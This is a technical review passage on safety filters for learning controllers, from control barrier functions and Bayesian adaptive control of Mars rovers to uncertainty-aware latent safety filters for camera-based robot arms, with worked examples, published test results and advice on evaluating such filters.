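A control Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from a target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and some available action must satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −γV

for a constant γ > 0, so that V shrinks towards zero.

The two conditions can conflict. If the robot's target is 0.2 metres from the wall and V = (x − 0.2)², the Lyapunov condition with γ = 2 requires v ≥ x − 0.2. The barrier condition requires v ≤ x − 0.5, and no speed satisfies both. The quadratic program therefore uses a slack variable δ to relax the Lyapunov condition to dV/dt ≤ −γV + δ. Its objective includes a penalty λδ². Dhiman and colleagues point out that this puts safety ahead of stability. The robot approaches the 0.5-metre limit and stays at least 0.3 metres short of its target.

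### How Fan et al. adapt the controller

*Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems* (Fan, Nguyen and colleagues; preprint 2019, conference paper 2020) combines the Lyapunov and barrier conditions with a model that learns while the vehicle drives. Fast Mars rovers motivated the work. Opportunity and Curiosity averaged about 3 kilometres a year, but a rover collecting samples for return to Earth might have to cover up to 10 kilometres in 99 Martian days.

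Their method, BALSA, starts with an approximate physical model. It records the difference between the measured acceleration and the model's prediction, and a Bayesian model learns the mean m(x) and standard deviation σ(x) of that difference. The controller then adds up four terms:

- the acceleration along the planned path
- a feedback correction for any deviation from the path
- an adaptive term that subtracts the predicted model error m(x)
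- the smallest further change that satisfies the Lyapunov and barrier conditions, from a quadratic program.

The method treats whatever error remains after the third term as random noise of size σ(x). This changes the barrier condition. Fan et al. use a function B that behaves like 1/g and rises to infinity at the edge of the failure set. Because B curves upwards, a random push towards the wall raises it by more than an equal push away lowers it, so noise increases B on average. The stochastic condition limits B's expected growth, including this increase. For the small robot with B = 1/g, and with the form of limit that Fan et al. used in their driving tests, it becomes

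v ≤ γg − σ²/g

The table gives the highest permitted approach speed when α and γ are both 1. A negative value means the robot must back away.

| Margin (m) | Exact model (m/s) | Error of up to 0.4 m/s | Random noise, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.50 |

Noise reduces speed less than a fixed error bound does far from the wall, because random pushes partly cancel out, but it reduces speed much more close to the wall.

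### The rover tests

In the first simulation, a car had to follow a path with obstacles on it while an unmodelled force slowed it and pulled it to the right. The controllers without the quadratic program broke the safety constraints, as did one that used it but did not learn. A controller with a fixed worst-case error bound stayed safe but had trouble following the path. BALSA stayed safe and followed the path well. For the first 10 seconds it had too little data to train its network, so it used a fixed upper limit on the uncertainty. Each control update took less than 4 milliseconds on a desktop processor, not counting model training, which runs separately.

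A second simulation compared three kinds of Bayesian model. One of them, ALPaCA, is a neural network with Bayesian regression on its last layer. The figures are average position errors, presumably in metres.

| Model | First minute | Second minute |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian process | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Network with dropout | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| ALPaCA | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The choice of model made little difference to accuracy, but the Gaussian process became too slow beyond 500 data points.

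Fan and colleagues then drove a one-fifth-scale car in figures of eight at 2 m/s over sand, gravel and rocks in a Mars-like test area. Learning reduced the mean tracking error from 1.42 to 0.80 and the largest from 6.0 to 2.3. These results are good evidence that the adaptive term works on real ground, but they measure path tracking rather than safety. The researchers report no collision rate, but they describe a run in which the car slowed down and avoided an obstacle they had placed on its path, although errors in its position estimate made the obstacle seem to move.

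### Safety "with probability 1"

Fan et al. claim that, under their assumptions, the vehicle stays safe with probability 1. Their proof builds on earlier theorems about barrier functions in noisy systems, one of which turned out to be false. According to that theorem, from *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020), a system stays safe with probability 1 if the expected rate of change of its safety margin g is always at least −g. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample. (This is Chuchu Fan, not the David Fan who led the rover work.) A particle moves along a line under random noise alone, and its margin is its position. The expected rate of change is zero, which satisfies the condition whenever the margin is positive, but the particle eventually crosses zero.

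Fan et al. used the other type of barrier, which rises to infinity at the boundary. So et al. could not confirm the original proof for this type, but they proved the result another way. They also showed that the controller's push away from the boundary must grow without limit, and fast enough, as the margin g shrinks. With constant noise, growth in proportion to 1/√g is too slow.

The small robot would have to reverse at 1.5 m/s with 10 centimetres of margin left and at 16 m/s with 1 centimetre. If its top reversing speed is 1 m/s, no action satisfies the condition once the margin is below 14 centimetres, and the noise will sometimes push the robot across the boundary. Every real vehicle has a top speed, so its probability of staying safe is below 1 unless the noise dies away near the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*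 (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) also proposes a barrier function for evaluating the probability of staying in the safe set, which seems a more useful figure for an engineer.

The claim also depends on the learned model. Fan et al. set the error left after the adaptive correction to zero and rely on σ(x) to cover everything else. This treats epistemic uncertainty as fresh noise at every moment, which can underestimate the effect of a persistent error. Schneider warned about this simplification. Fan et al. acknowledge that their approximation does not match the random process in the theorem, but consider it reasonable until better learning methods are available.

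They also assume that G, the effect of the controls, is known exactly and that the controller can invert it to find the action for any desired acceleration. Ice breaks this assumption because the same steering angle or brake pressure has a much smaller effect on it. The theorem also assumes the vehicle's state is known, but the test car's position estimate drifted. The "probability 1" therefore applies to an idealized vehicle whose noise the model has estimated correctly, and is not a measured or predicted reliability for the rover.

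### Enlarging a region of proven stability

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues used a Lyapunov function to decide where a system could safely collect data. They aimed to find the region of attraction, the set of states from which a given policy always returns the system to its target without leaving the set. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had already learned this region through experiments, and the 2017 method also improves the policy.

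In discrete time, a region of the form V(x) ≤ c is a region of attraction if every step from inside it lowers V. The next state is uncertain, so Berkenkamp et al. require the decrease even for an unfavourable prediction:

V(μ(x)) + Lβs(x) < V(x)

Here μ(x) is the predicted next state under the policy, s(x) is its standard deviation, β is the multiplier that makes the interval valid, and L limits how fast V can change. The program checks a slightly stricter version of the condition at every point on a grid, so that the check also covers the states between grid points.

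Suppose the state is a pendulum's tilt x in degrees and V = |x|. The model predicts that the tilt shrinks to 0.8x in one step, with an error of up to 0.02x², which grows with the tilt because there are fewer data at larger angles. The condition 0.8x + 0.02x² < x holds for tilts below 10 degrees. If new data halve the error, the condition holds for tilts below 20 degrees.

The algorithm repeatedly finds the policy with the largest region it can prove safe, tries an informative action from which the system will stay inside that region, and updates the model. In one example with limited control force, it found the largest possible safe region after 30 measurements. The method also trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum, which never fell during learning.

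With probability at least 1 − δ, every region the algorithm certifies lies inside the true region of attraction. The guarantee requires a known Lyapunov function, limits on how fast the dynamics can change, an initial policy that is stable near the target, and a valid β, which is as hard to obtain here as in SafeOpt. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as staying in the region of attraction, which is different from meeting a safety criterion. A car that starts 1 metre left of the lane centre might swing 0.6 metres to the right of it before settling. This is stable, but the car would hit a barrier 0.5 metres to the right of the centre. A car can also circle a car park forever without hitting anything or converging to a target. A designer who needs both properties can accept only values of c for which every state with V(x)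 ≤ c also has a margin of zero or more.

### When no action satisfies the condition

Uncertainty about G causes a problem that uncertainty about f does not. If the effect of the brakes is uncertain, braking harder makes the outcome more uncertain too. Dhiman and colleagues dropped Fan et al.'s assumption that G is known and learned f and G together. Their condition has to hold with a chosen probability, which for a single barrier leads to

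expected value of (dg/dt + αg) ≥ c × its standard deviation

The standard deviation now depends on u, so the constraint is no longer linear and the problem becomes a second-order cone program. This program is still convex, so any local optimum is also the best overall, and solvers handle it quickly.

In *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints* (2022), Long, Dhiman and colleagues also allowed the barrier function to be uncertain, as when a robot's sensors give only a rough outline of an obstacle. They set c = √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the required probability. This value is valid for any distribution with the given mean and variance, but it rises steeply as p approaches 1. Suppose the barrier condition requires a deceleration of 4 m/s², and the real deceleration is the commanded one multiplied by a factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1.

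| Required probability | Command needed, any distribution (m/s²) | Command needed, normal distribution (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 99% | about 800 | 5.2 |

A car that can brake at 6 m/s² has no valid action at 95% under the first rule, but it has one even at 99% if the factor is normally distributed. The infeasibility therefore comes mostly from not knowing the distribution's shape. If the standard deviation times c reaches 1, no command is strong enough, because braking harder raises the required allowance by at least as much as it raises the expected deceleration.

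*Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a valid action to exist at a given moment. These conditions describe a balance between reaching the safety goal and keeping the Gaussian process's prediction error low. In the braking example, the practical remedy would be to collect data on hard braking before the car needs to brake hard. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also addresses feasibility, for barriers such as the distance margin of a car that controls its acceleration. But a valid action now does not guarantee a valid action a moment later, unless the system also stays within a safe set computed for its real limits.

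Long and colleagues tested their method on a simulated wheeled robot in 10 environments with unknown obstacles. The ordinary quadratic program, which ignored uncertainty, followed the desired path most closely but failed in several environments. The cone program based on worst-case error bounds strayed furthest from the path. The probabilistic cone program with p = 0.8 fell between the two in how closely it followed the path, and lower values of p brought the robot closer to the path at a higher risk of collision. Solving the ordinary program took 8.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 10.9 for the probabilistic program and 12.2 for the worst-case one. The cone programs therefore add little computation time, but the researchers warn that large error bounds can leave the worst-case program without a solution.

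### Relaxing the barrier

Fan et al. added a slack variable to the barrier condition as well, so that the program always has a solution. If the condition requires more braking than the car can supply, the car brakes as hard as it can, which at least makes the collision slower. Their safety guarantee does not cover these cases.

A squared penalty on the slack also weakens the condition slightly even when the brakes are strong enough to meet it. Suppose the filter must add 4 m/s² of braking, and the program minimizes u² + pd², where u is the added braking, d is the shortfall and p is the penalty weight. The solution is u = 4p/(1 + p). With p = 10 the filter adds 3.64 m/s², and with p = 1,000 it adds 3.996 m/s². A designer who relaxes the barrier therefore needs a high weight, and should record every use of the slack as a possible safety violation.

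A car can also end up outside the safe set when, for example, another driver cuts in. A barrier based on 1/g fails there, but the simpler condition dg/dt ≥ −αg still works because it requires the margin g to rise when g is negative. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Bayesian Learning for Fail-Operational Control in Autonomous Driving*, built a controller on the discrete-time version. If the following distance is 2 metres too short and α is 0.1 per step, the shortfall after the next step must be at most 1.8 metres. A Gaussian process learns the disturbances during the drive. Each new data point replaces the least relevant one, which takes about N² operations for N stored points instead of N³. In simulated cruise control, the car quickly returned to a safe state after surrounding cars manoeuvred aggressively.

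### A buffer that shrinks with the tracking error

Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, base the allowance on how well the machine is currently following a model, not on a probability distribution. Their controller simulates a reference model that behaves as the machine ideally should. An adaptive law adjusts estimates of the machine's unknown parameters so that the real state follows the reference. The safety filter acts on the reference and keeps its margin at least as large as the difference between the two margins:

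g(x_ref) ≥ |g(x) − g(x_ref)|

The real margin g(x) is then never negative.

The filter maintains this gap by subtracting a buffer from the permitted approach speed. With one state variable, the buffer is Ψ|e|/g(x_ref), where e is the tracking error, g(x_ref) is the reference margin and Ψ is the largest effect that the remaining parameter error could have. If Ψ is 0.5 m/s, the tracking error is 0.2 metres and the reference margin is 1 metre, the buffer is 0.1 m/s. It falls to 0.01 m/s when the error falls to 0.02 metres. Fisher and colleagues prove that the tracking error, and with it this buffer, goes to zero over time, even if the parameter estimates never become exact. Only a constant buffer remains, which the designer can make as small as desired.

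In a simulation, a weight on a spring and damper of unknown strength had to avoid a round pillar while following a path that ended inside it. Two earlier adaptive barrier methods kept the weight safe, but at a distance from the pillar that depended on the initial uncertainty in the parameters. The error-based buffer let the weight get much closer. A second version, which also works when the effect of the controls is uncertain, let it get closer still, but its commands began to jitter after about 12 seconds.

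The buffer reduces unnecessary caution for machines whose dynamics are known except for a few constant parameters within known ranges. A rover on changing ground would not qualify, because its parameters would not stay constant. Fisher et al. also leave limits on control strength to future work, so their guarantee does not cover a car whose brakes are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition.

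## Safety filters for controllers that learn from camera images

Barrier functions and grid-based reachability need a state made of known variables, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. A robot arm pulling a block out of a wooden tower has only camera images and the position of its own gripper, and nobody can write down the few variables that determine whether the tower will fall. Researchers therefore train a world model, which learns its own variables, and compute a safe set in terms of these variables. Errors become harder to notice because the learned variables have no units and an engineer can't check them against physical measurements.

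### From images to a safety value

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) compress colour images of a simulated car, each 128 by 128 pixels (49,152 numbers), into a latent state of 544 numbers. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. When the next image arrives, an encoder combines it with the prediction to produce a corrected latent state. Training favours latent states from which a decoder can rebuild the image, and predictions that agree with the corrected states.

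This training does not ensure that the latent state keeps information about hazards. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting a task's reward and still differ in a variable needed to choose a safe action. For example, leaving out a patch of oil that covers a few pixels adds very little to the decoder's reconstruction error.

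The safety criterion comes from labels that mark each recorded moment as a failure or not. A classifier learns to predict the label from the latent state, and its output is the margin function. Seo and colleagues recorded 720 attempts by a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, of which 150 never touched the tower, 480 succeeded and 90 ended in a collapse.

The classifier recognises a fallen tower, but the filter also has to recognise one that is about to fall. Reinforcement learning therefore trains a value function using the discounted recursion from reachability and transitions from the world model. The program encodes a recorded image and predicts up to 20 or 30 successive latent states without further images. Training produces a safety value V for every latent state and a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest value. During operation, the filter predicts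 the latent state a proposed action leads to, allows the action if that state's value is above a small threshold, and otherwise uses the fallback policy.

### How an optimistic prediction becomes an overconfident value

Seo and colleagues give the example of a car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, it showed the car jumping out and reappearing on safe ground.

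Suppose the present margin is 0.8 and the car is so close to an obstacle that it will collide, with a margin of −1, whether it goes straight, left or right. Ignoring the discount, an accurate model gives every action a value of min(0.8, −1) = −1. If the model wrongly predicts that going straight leads to clear ground with a value of 0.9, that action gets a value of min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8. Because V is the highest action value, the state also gets a value of 0.8. The fallback policy picks the action with the highest value, so it drives straight into the obstacle. Earlier states take their values from the states they lead to, so the error spreads backwards along the approach.

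An overly pessimistic prediction does much less harm than an overly optimistic one, because the controller can usually choose another action. The recursion selects for optimistic errors, just as a planner does when it picks, from many paths, the one with the largest predicted margin.

### Treating disagreement as failure

The method proposed by Seo and colleagues, UNISafe, counts a predicted step as a failure if an ensemble disagrees about it too much. Five or ten small networks each predict a mean and a variance for the next latent state. For two networks that predict the same standard deviation σ for one latent variable, and whose means differ by Δ, the disagreement score is

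u = ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−Δ²/(4σ²)))

The score is zero when the means agree. When the means differ by 1, the score is 0.12 if both networks predict a standard deviation of 1, and 0.68 if both predict 0.25. Differences that random noise could explain therefore add little to the score, which makes it a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The score depends on the present state and the action because the predicted state alone can look familiar. The car that jumped out of the forbidden region landed in a state that appeared often in the training data. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a detector that used only latent states led to a value function that identified 56% of the unsafe states, compared with 95% for the ensemble score.

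Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε from held-out recordings, treating each recording as one item. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not the share of unfamiliar steps that the filter misses, because there are no unfamiliar examples to calibrate with. With a threshold 0.3 higher, the value function recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

The margin function becomes

g = min{ classifier output, κ(ε − u) }

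where κ is a positive scaling constant. Training the value function on this margin makes the filter avoid uncertain steps and also the states from which it could no longer avoid them, much as Dyna-SAuR does for known state variables. If even the fallback's action has a score above ε, the robot halts and requests human help. That is reasonable for an arm at a table but would be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

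In simulation, the researchers compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, an earlier filter that ignores uncertainty. They started with 1,000 drives that avoided every unsafe state and added random drives, some of which crashed. The table gives each value function's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states it classified correctly.

| Random drives added | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
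|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The ensemble helped while recordings of failure were scarce and made no difference once there were plenty.

In a second simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with LatentSafe and 20% with UNISafe, while the share that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. On the real Jenga tower, the researchers replayed 50 command sequences that had caused a collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. Two of UNISafe's three authors also created LatentSafe, so these tests compare a group's newer method with its older one.

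### Adapting the threshold to inconsistent values

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, leave the value function as it is and change the threshold during operation. Their method, ACoFi, uses the value Q(z, a) of taking action a in latent state z. One step later, when a new image has arrived, the program recalculates this value with the discounted recursion. If the first value was 0.9 and the new one is 0.4, the earlier estimate was too high by 0.5. Adaptive conformal inference turns the history of these overestimates into an allowance q, and the main controller's next action passes only if

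Q ≥ q + γδ + (1 − γ)g

where g is the present margin, γ is the discount factor and δ is the smallest acceptable value. With γ = 0.98, δ = 0.1 and g = 2, the threshold is 0.14 when q is zero and 0.64 when q is 0.5. An action with a value of 0.4 would pass in the first case but not in the second.

Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the next learned value falls below their filter's bound in at most a chosen share α of steps. The theorem concerns this learned value, which may be wrong. They assume that errors in the value correlate with changes in real safety, and they call the result a soft guarantee.

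In tests with a simulated car whose speed and steering varied randomly, runs lasted about 600 steps. The average number of steps with too low a value was 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. The difference was larger in CarGoal, a harder simulated driving task, which was tested in 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Controller | Steps with too low a value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 5.9 |
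| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

The middle column counts the steps at which the learned value function rated the state as unsafe, not collisions, so it omits any dangerous state that the function wrongly rated as safe. Both filters also gave up about four fifths of the goals. The value function learned from the simulator's true distance to the nearest obstacle, so the tests left out the errors that a classifier trained on labels would have added.

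### Measuring the gap between prediction and observation

Cao and Bansal object that UNISafe and ACoFi both rely on indirect signals. The networks in an ensemble can all be wrong in the same way, and a value function learned from a faulty world model can be self-consistent but wrong. Their own filter measures the error e, the straight-line distance between each predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the next image.

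At every step, the filter then does the following:

- It adds the latest error to a list and uses adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius q that should cover most errors.
- It predicts the latent state that the proposed action leads to.
- It searches all latent states within q of that prediction for the lowest safety value.
- It passes the action if this lowest value is above the threshold, and otherwise uses the fallback.

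Suppose the value at the predicted state is 0.6, and it falls by 0.4 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.4. With a radius of 1.5, the lowest value is 0. This is below the 0.15 threshold that Cao and Bansal used in simulation, so the fallback takes over.

A large radius can include latent states that correspond to no possible image, so the researchers cap it at a value calibrated on held-out recordings. The filter sets the radius to this cap at the start of a run, when it has few errors on which to base it. On the real robot, the search raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, within the 67 available.

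### The slippery car

To compare the three signals, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives without any slippery ground. They then added a zone where the car moved at 1.5 times its speed in training, with an obstacle to avoid.

UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and the score stayed below its threshold until the collision. A map of the score across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the zone and the ground around it. An ensemble's output depends only on the latent state and the action. The networks had presumably been trained on enough ordinary driving in those positions to make similar predictions of the next position, but those predictions were wrong.

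ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Each new value was at least as high as the previous one implied, so the value function rated the drive as getting safer while the car sped towards the obstacle. The threshold did not rise, and the car crashed.

The latent prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, because the images showed it further along than predicted. The radius grew, the lowest value fell, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

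The test is good evidence that an ensemble can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low, but it is an illustration and gives no collision rates. It also falls outside what Seo and colleagues claimed for UNISafe, because they assumed no unknown disturbances during operation and warned that predictions can be wrong even in familiar regions.

### Results with robot arms

In Cao and Bansal's larger simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of which failed. The researchers first tested it under familiar conditions, where its only errors were those left over from training. They then created a mismatch by doubling or halving the time each prediction covered, or by delaying the images by two or four steps.

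Under familiar conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. With the mismatches, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and repeatedly switched to the fallback, which left the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more attempts unfinished than under familiar conditions. They attribute this to the main controller, which had never learned to resume after an intervention, and argue that an unfinished attempt matters less than a broken vase.

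A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed outside. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total.

| Condition | Failed throws that the filters prevented |
|---|---|
| Familiar throws | All four filters prevented a significant number |
| Sudden, forceful throws | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe prevented many, LatentSafe and ACoFi few |
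| Images delayed by 10 steps (0.67 seconds) | Cao and Bansal's filter prevented the most, and the next best prevented half as many |

The replays of successful throws are an important check because a filter could prevent every failure by freezing the arm and keeping the tomato in the dustpan, which would also spoil every good throw. Cao and Bansal report that their method preserves task completion overall. In a replay, however, the recorded commands do not respond to the filter's interventions, so these runs could not reveal the stalling that UNISafe showed in simulation.

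The designers of one of the methods ran all of these comparisons, chose the tasks and trained the rival filters. Delayed images and a hidden change of speed favor a filter that measures prediction error, while UNISafe's own tests used hazards missing from the training data, which favor an ensemble. The forceful throws are the fairest test, and the two filters did about equally well on them. No independent team has yet tested all three filters on tasks that their designers didn't choose.

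### What the coverage theorem does not promise

Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their simulation settings, there is at least a 95% probability that the share of such misses over T steps is at most 0.3 + 17/T. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the share is at most 0.45 + 17/T. The arm takes 15 steps per second, so the limit for a ten-second run is about 56% of steps, and the theorem allows up to a quarter of runs to exceed that limit by any amount.

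The limit applies only to an average, so all the misses could occur in the second before a collision. It also holds only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration recordings. The filter can break this condition, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge, because it makes the robot perform recovery movements that the recordings may not contain.

The safety value can be wrong even if the radius always contains the true latent state, because the value function was trained on trajectories at normal speed. A car that moves at 1 metre per second and turns by up to 1.25 radians per second can follow a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres. At 1.5 metres per second, its tightest circle has a radius of 1.2 metres. A value function trained at the lower speed therefore overestimates how tightly the faster car can turn, even if the position estimate is exact. Searching for the lowest value nearby adds caution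 that may make up for this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it adds enough.

The error may also be too small. The encoder infers the "observed" latent state from both the image and the predicted state, so if it relies heavily on the prediction, the observed state will be close to the predicted one even when the prediction is poor. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

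### Predictions that drift back to familiar states

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in environments that, unlike the slippery car's, had not changed. The paper studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, the system on which Seo and colleagues and Cao and Bansal built their filters. Its four simulated tasks included balancing a pole and running on two legs.

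Each model predicted 50 steps without new images, and the same actions were then run in the simulator so that the body positions could be compared. From familiar starting states, the error grew steadily while the ensemble's disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, although the predictions were still wrong. The predicted states had moved towards regions with plenty of training data, where the networks agree. In a model that predicted joint positions directly, unfamiliar starts led to unstable predictions and high disagreement, which at least gives a warning.

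The models also systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave, probably because the regions with the most data came from successful behaviour. Berger and colleagues did not test safety values, but if most recordings show safe behaviour, the same drift would tend to make dangerous trajectories look safe, like that of the car that jumped to clear ground.

UNISafe partly protects against this. Its value function depends on the smallest margin along a trajectory, so one step with high disagreement marks the whole trajectory as unsafe, even if disagreement falls afterwards. A slow drift that never causes high disagreement would still go undetected. Cao and Bansal's filter corrects its latent state with every new image, so errors do not build up this way during operation. However, its value function still comes from long predictions made without images.

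Berger and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Their evidence for the drift comes partly from two-dimensional pictures of a much larger latent space, and they tested only one family of world models. But they measured the mismatch between disagreement and error directly, over five training runs per task. They were also not promoting a rival filter, so their study is the most independent evidence here that low disagreement does not imply a correct prediction.

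### Disturbances in a latent space

The safety value can also be overconfident even when the world model correctly predicts the range of outcomes, because the usual recursion averages over them. If an action leads to a value of 0.5 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.35 and the action passes the safety filter.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces the average with a worst case, as reachability analysis does for a gust of wind. In its example, a robot arm slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the result depends on how oily the spatula is, which the cameras can't see. The disturbance bound is hard to define because a latent state has no variable for oil that engineers could limit, as they can limit wind speed in a model of gusts.

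LUCID lets an opponent alter the world model's predicted distribution by a limited amount, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the opponent shifts the mean of one variable by Δ and leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²). A limit of 2 therefore allows a shift of up to 2σ, which gives the opponent more freedom where the model predicts a wide range of outcomes. A second limit excludes latent states that look unlike the training data, since the opponent could otherwise produce failures that are physically impossible. Both limits are set by conformal prediction on held-out recordings.

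Seo and Bajcsy tested LUCID on a simulated car for which they could calculate the true safe set. When random disturbances pushed the car off course, it failed in 21.8% of runs with the averaging filter and in 2.1% with LUCID. With a filter that used the worst of ten sampled predictions, it failed in 3.4% of runs, but that filter also classified 16% of the safe states as unsafe, compared with 2% for LUCID. In tests with a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

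The simulated training data included the same disturbances as the tests, so the world model had learned how widely outcomes could vary. Cao and Bansal's training data did not include the slippery zone. A model trained without examples of such a jump in speed would probably predict a narrow range of positions, so LUCID's opponent would have little ability to simulate one.

### Hazards that the machine meets for the first time

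Error feedback helps with a new hazard if prediction errors appear while there is still time to act. In the slippery-road example, there was some distance between the edge of the slippery zone and the obstacle. If the obstacle had been right at the edge, the first large error would have appeared only when the car hit it.

The radius also takes time to grow. Cao and Bansal used a target miss rate of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05 in both of their arm studies, so each miss lowers the working miss rate by 0.04. Suppose a robot has made 100 small errors in a row, its working miss rate is 0.2, and every error from then on is large. Because the radius is a high percentile of all past errors, it stays small through the first three large errors and becomes large only after the fourth. At 15 steps per second, four steps take about a quarter of a second, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second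 travels about 5 metres. A larger step size would shorten the delay but make the filter overreact to isolated errors.

UNISafe can keep the controller out of an unfamiliar situation before anything goes wrong, provided the ensemble's predictions disagree. A designer could check disagreement before each step and prediction error after it. Using both checks would miss fewer hazards than using either alone, but the controller would probably also stall more often.

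Neither check detects a harm that the labels leave out. Suppose someone puts a lit candle beside the arm that carries the globe, and the recordings include candles but no fires. The world model may predict the arm's movement past the flame accurately, in which case the networks' predictions agree and the prediction error is small. The classifier was trained only to recognize toppled vases, so it gives a high margin as the arm's plastic cover passes over the candle. The filter would need new labels or a written rule about flames to treat that state as a failure.

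## Testing the controller and judging the evidence

A test that counts only toppled vases would not detect the danger from the candle either. An assessor should therefore examine the criterion before the machine moves, then test the uncertainty estimate, the filter and the fallback separately. If they are tested together and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell which part prevented an accident, or whether there was any danger.

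### Testing the criterion against known hazards

An assessor can test the safety criterion without a controller or a learned model. The assessor collects accident reports, near misses and staged failures, preferably from people who had no part in writing the criterion, and computes the margin for each recorded state. The assessor then counts the harmful states with a margin of zero or more. Even one is a sign that the criterion has failed. The collection should also include harmless states, such as a car parked normally in a garage, because a criterion that forbids them will stop the machine unnecessarily.

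Every test needs a way to decide which states were harmful. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues call whatever makes this decision the oracle, and recommend that every test report name it. If the oracle makes the same errors as the filter, the test will not detect them. The CarGoal test of ACoFi had this weakness. Wang and colleagues also warn that a criterion based only on collisions can miss excessive force, spills and dropped objects.

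### Testing coverage while the controller is acting

In this test, the controller runs the machine while the program records each prediction interval before the action and the true outcome afterward. The assessor should count how many outcomes fall inside their intervals, with separate counts for each hazard, each number of steps ahead, and the moments just before the machine violates the safety criterion. Suppose 9,100 of 10,000 intervals contain the true outcome, but only 21 of the 60 intervals from the last second before a violation contain it. Coverage is then 91% overall but 35% just before a violation, so the intervals are much less reliable when the controller has to act to prevent one.

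Wang and colleagues also suggest comparing the uncertainty in harmless but unfamiliar scenes with the uncertainty just before a violation. An estimate that rises at every unusual billboard but stays low when the model's predicted braking distance is wrong would often stop the car without making it safer.

A recording contains only the action that the controller took. To check whether the controller chose well, Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating the same candidate actions in both the learned model and an independent simulator. Suppose the model predicts a clearance of 0.6 metres for path A and 0.4 metres for path B, but in the simulator A overlaps the obstacle by 0.1 metres and B clears it by 0.5 metres. The controller would choose A and hit the obstacle, although B was safe. Wang and colleagues found no established protocol for such comparisons.

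### Testing the filter with the dynamics changed

The assessor next changes something the model has not learned, such as the load, the tyres or the delay before the brakes respond, and increases the change in steps. The slippery-car test was one such step. The assessor counts violations and completed tasks, records the smallest margin, and compares the results with the same runs without the filter. If the designer claims that the filter works whenever the brakes can supply at least 5 m/s² of deceleration, a collision at 5.5 m/s² refutes the claim. A collision at 3 m/s² falls outside the claim, but it helps the operator decide where the car should not drive.

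Suppose a delivery vehicle attempts the same 200 trips on worn tyres in three configurations.

| Configuration | Collisions | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 24 | 176 |
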